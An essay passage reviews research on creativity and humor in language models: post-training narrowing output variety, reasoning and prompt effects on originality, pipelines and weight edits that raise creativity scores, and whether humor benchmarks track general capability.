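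Experts lean toward familiar ideas, at least in science. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate hypotheses that 26 models proposed from puzzles in the scientists' own papers, which yielded 25,139 sets of ratings after exclusions. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on how likely it seemed to be true as on how novel it was. The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Novelty still made a hypothesis more appealing, but a model trained on these choices would learn to propose safe ideas.

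Another problem is that people disagree about jokes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected opinions from 25 people on each of many answers to open-ended requests. Reward models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A reward model is therefore likely to give an unreliable score to a joke that half an audience loves and half hates.

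### Higher scores, fewer words

Schapiro and colleagues compared five small models before and after instruction tuning. Each model took the Divergent Association Task (DAT) 40 times, naming ten unrelated nouns each time, so it could use at most 400 different words.

| Model | DAT score before | DAT score after | Different words before | Different words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
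| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 |

All five models used fewer different words after tuning. The rise in the average score is less certain, since Qwen's score fell and Gemma accounts for more than 60% of the total gain. Some of the earlier variety may have been accidental, because untuned models continue a text instead of following instructions. The comparison also can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the rest of instruction tuning.

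Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not stop GPT-5.4 from repeating "quasar". The word appeared in 39 of 40 answers at the lowest temperature tested and in all 40 at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in every answer at every temperature. Not all tuned models repeat words this often. Cohere's Command R+ used 351 different words and still ranked 14th of 55 models on the DAT.

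Models also repeat themselves on the more natural requests of NoveltyBench and Hivemind, where those with higher MMLU-Pro scores tended to give less varied answers. NoveltyBench repeats requests such as "Tell me a riddle" and gives an answer less credit if it is functionally equivalent to an earlier one. Hivemind uses the requests collected by Jiang and colleagues. Each correlation comes from fewer than 30 models, none in the GPT-5 class, and the weaker one, for NoveltyBench, could be due to chance.

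Stronger models may repeat themselves because they are more capable or because companies have trained them more heavily to please users. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B help separate these explanations, since they are the same size and differ mainly in post-training. Their MMLU-Pro scores were close, at 63% and 66%, but the newer model scored lower on both NoveltyBench (2.87, compared with 3.72) and Hivemind (0.13, compared with 0.18). Post-training can evidently reduce variety a good deal without changing capability much, although this is only one pair of models.

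Some narrow habits start before instruction tuning. Bao and colleagues found that every model was much less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect. In 91% of the cases where the scientists proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Models without instruction tuning were not consistently better. The researchers suspect that the habit comes from the training text, since journals publish few negative results.

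### The river of time

Different companies' models can also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity with embeddings, the lists of numbers that also underlie DAT scores. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

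These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one request normally are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't explain all of the repetition. But nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people would repeat one another less.

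The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two prominent groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver. They dispute the description of two groups, but not that one idea dominates. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example overstates how similar the models' answers are in general.

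Verbalized sampling tests whether a model can produce answers that it seldom gives. The user asks for several answers, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for five jokes makes the model go beyond the most typical joke, which it tends to give when asked for only one.

Schaeffer and colleagues unintentionally tested half of this method in their study of metaphors. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model gave several metaphors without being asked to. The 750 answers compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in those 132 answers. The researchers measured variety as an effective number of ideas, which is *e* raised to the entropy and equals 3 when three ideas are equally common. It was 6.2 for all the answers and 1.9 for those with a single metaphor. Some models could therefore produce many more ideas than appeared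 in their single-metaphor answers.

The trial has limits. Five models wrote most of the lists, and a list almost by definition contains more variety than a single answer. The models also gave no probabilities, though these may be the weaker half of the method, because a model's stated probabilities may not match how often it would give each answer. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues found in a separate test that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that much of the narrowness reflects how the models answer by default.

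The effect of this repetition on humor scores depends on how many jokes one person reads. A voter in MWAHAHA saw one joke from each of two systems, so repetition did little to hurt a system's score. LaughBench requested jokes over several months, and the person reading them would have noticed every formula that a model repeated. Post-training could therefore raise a model's score in MWAHAHA and lower it on LaughBench without changing what the model can write.

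### Does reasoning widen the search?

Reasoning models might produce more varied ideas, since they can consider several before answering. In the study by Bao and colleagues, hypotheses from seven reasoning models were about as varied as the scientists' own, while those from nineteen other models were more alike. The study measured this variety by comparing embeddings of the texts, without using the scientists' ratings. The two groups of models also differed in ways other than reasoning.

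*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of reasoning better, by switching it on and off in the same four models. With reasoning on, three of the four produced better but less varied research ideas. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Bao and colleagues, who compared ideas from different models. Those ideas can vary widely as a group even if each model repeats similar ideas.

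That possibility makes mixing models attractive. Jiang and colleagues warn that models may be too alike for this to help much, but *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that a pool of 100 product ideas, 25 from each of four models, was almost as varied as ideas from people. The same study found the least variety in o3-mini, a reasoning model, although it had scored higher for variety than GPT-4o on Hivemind. Variety on one task therefore seems to be a poor guide to variety on another.

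Reasoning has a clearer benefit for quality. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored higher for scientific creativity when they reasoned for longer, though the gains eventually shrank. Telling a model to think step by step is less dependable. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that such a prompt did not raise originality across all models.

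### "Be creative"

Beaty and colleagues tested how reasoning and instructions affected models' scores on the five tasks they had also given to people. None of the tasks involved humor. They told 18 models to "be creative" in one run and to "be effective" in another, and scores were 1.40 standard units higher with the creative instruction. Turning reasoning on in 10 other models raised scores by 0.34 units.

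These units are easy to misread, because they don't measure how far a model moved up the scale. Beaty and colleagues calculated each figure as

average change / standard deviation of the changes across models.

A small gain that nearly every model shares can therefore produce a large figure. If the changes follow a bell curve, 1.40 means that about 92% of models improved, and 0.34 means that about 63% did. With only ten models, 0.34 is too small to distinguish from no effect. The 1.40 figure is also a gain over another instruction, "Be effective", which may have pushed models toward ordinary answers. The gain over a neutral request could be smaller.

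The gain from the creative instruction shows that the scores depend on how a model interprets the task. If a short instruction raises a score, the model already had the ability and wasn't using it. The ability is more likely to be missing when no instruction helps, though a better prompt might still raise the score.

This dependence is a problem for a capability measure mainly because the models appear to have gained unequally, which can change their ranking. The 1.40 figure means that the standard deviation of the gains was 1/1.40, or 71%, of the average gain, so it was common for a model to gain only a third of the average or well over one and a half times as much. Random error accounts for some of that spread, but *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability* also found real differences. Some models were original under most prompts, while others needed a particular one, such as an instruction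 to adopt a persona.

A ranking based on one prompt mixes ability with how well the prompt suits each model. A fairer test would use practice items to choose the best of several prompts for each model, then use that prompt on new items. Also reporting each model's score with a plain request would show how creative it is for people who don't know the best prompt.

### Making a model funnier on purpose

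Even with a good prompt, a model has to do everything at once. In *HumorSkills*, Kim and Chilton instead divided meme caption writing into stages, with captions meant for young people who like captioned pictures on Instagram.

1. GPT-4o describes the picture in detail and suggests what might be funny about it.
2. It thinks of everyday conflicts that resemble the scene, such as a breakup or a bad group project.
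3. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on 80 popular captions writes 15 captions about the picture and 15 that also use the conflicts.
4. A GPT-4o judge ranks all 30 and keeps the best five.

For a photo of someone hosing down a demolition site, one generated caption was "me mopping up my last relationship." Thirty-two people rated captions from 1 to 5 without knowing that a machine had written any of them. The system's captions averaged 2.27, compared with 2.06 for GPT-4o's and 2.35 for the most popular human captions. The difference between the system and the humans narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), so a small human advantage is still likely. The system also beat GPT-4o on ordinary snapshots and museum art.

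The older, weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the system's captions because OpenAI's service blocked training GPT-4o on the examples, which it classed as "sensitive content." With help from GPT-4o at the other stages, the system still beat GPT-4o working alone. This suggests that the captions GPT-4o writes alone understate what current models can do. However, the system kept the best five of 30 captions, while GPT-4o wrote only five. Kim and Chilton acknowledge that a more elaborate prompt might have closed some of the gap.

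They did not test whether general capability changed. It probably did not improve much, since they added only a sequence of instructions, a selection step and a small amount of training on captions. The result is better evidence that people can get funnier captions by organizing a model's existing abilities than that funnier captions indicate a more capable model.

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, altered models directly and did check for side effects. They gave six small open models pairs of contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise." For each weight (one of a model's adjustable numbers), they calculated

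importance = size of the weight × strength of the signal reaching it,

added up over all the words in the instructions. They then strengthened the weights that ranked near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others. The method needs no examples of creative work.

The altered models' DAT scores rose by up to 14 percentile points relative to people's scores. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the researchers chose each model's settings by their effect on the DAT. Ratings by 720 people are better evidence. The raters judged the altered models' unusual uses for objects more original by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and their ideas for game-show challenges more original by 0.40. The uses also became less practical.

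But general capability declined. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by about three percentage points on average. Schapiro, Park and colleagues then tried to protect that knowledge by not changing weights that were important for exam questions. This roughly halved the number of altered weights, but accuracy fell slightly more than it had without the protection. They conclude that creative thinking and factual knowledge are entangled in these models, although their way of choosing weights may be too crude to separate the two.

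Anyone who used the DAT to measure general capability would have concluded that these models had improved, even though their knowledge scores had fallen. The three-point loss is small and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show that gains in creativity always reduce knowledge, but it does show that a creativity score can rise without any gain in general capability. HumorGen may be a similar case for humor.

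### The reply that every test can be trained for

A defender of humor tests can reply that companies can train for any benchmark. OpenAI tuned some of its models for ARC-AGI, and few people concluded that visual puzzles are unrelated to reasoning. On this view, a test's value depends on how it ranks models that nobody has prepared for it.

HumorSkills and CreativityNeuro both involved deliberate work on particular models, so neither affects a comparison between models that have had no such work. Someone running a humor test can ask developers what they trained their models on, and leave out or label any model trained for the test.

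The reply is also reasonable when what a model learns in training carries over to new material. If a model practices mathematics and then solves unfamiliar problems, it has learned some mathematics, because the answers are right whoever checks them. A model that practices jokes may only have learned what its raters like. To show that it has learned more, it would have to amuse people with different tastes, on subjects it hadn't practiced. HumorSkills succeeded on a new subject with its museum captions, but the raters came from the same kind of audience.

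Researchers can't avoid the effects of ordinary post-training by leaving out the affected models, because every widely used chatbot has been through it. Companies make different choices in post-training about caution, tone and how hard to push toward popular answers. These choices can change how funny a model is without changing how well it reasons.

How much damage this does depends on the range of models. Suppose differences in ability spread models' humor scores by a standard deviation of *s*, and unrelated differences in habits add a spread of *h*. The correlation with general capability is then multiplied by

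*s*/√(*s*² + *h*²).

If *h* is half of *s*, a correlation of 0.7 falls only to 0.63. Among the best models, ability might vary a quarter as much while habits vary as widely as before. The same correlation would then fall to about 0.31, before counting the other effects of a narrow range. A humor test could therefore separate weak models from strong ones quite well but rank the strongest largely by how companies had trained them to behave.
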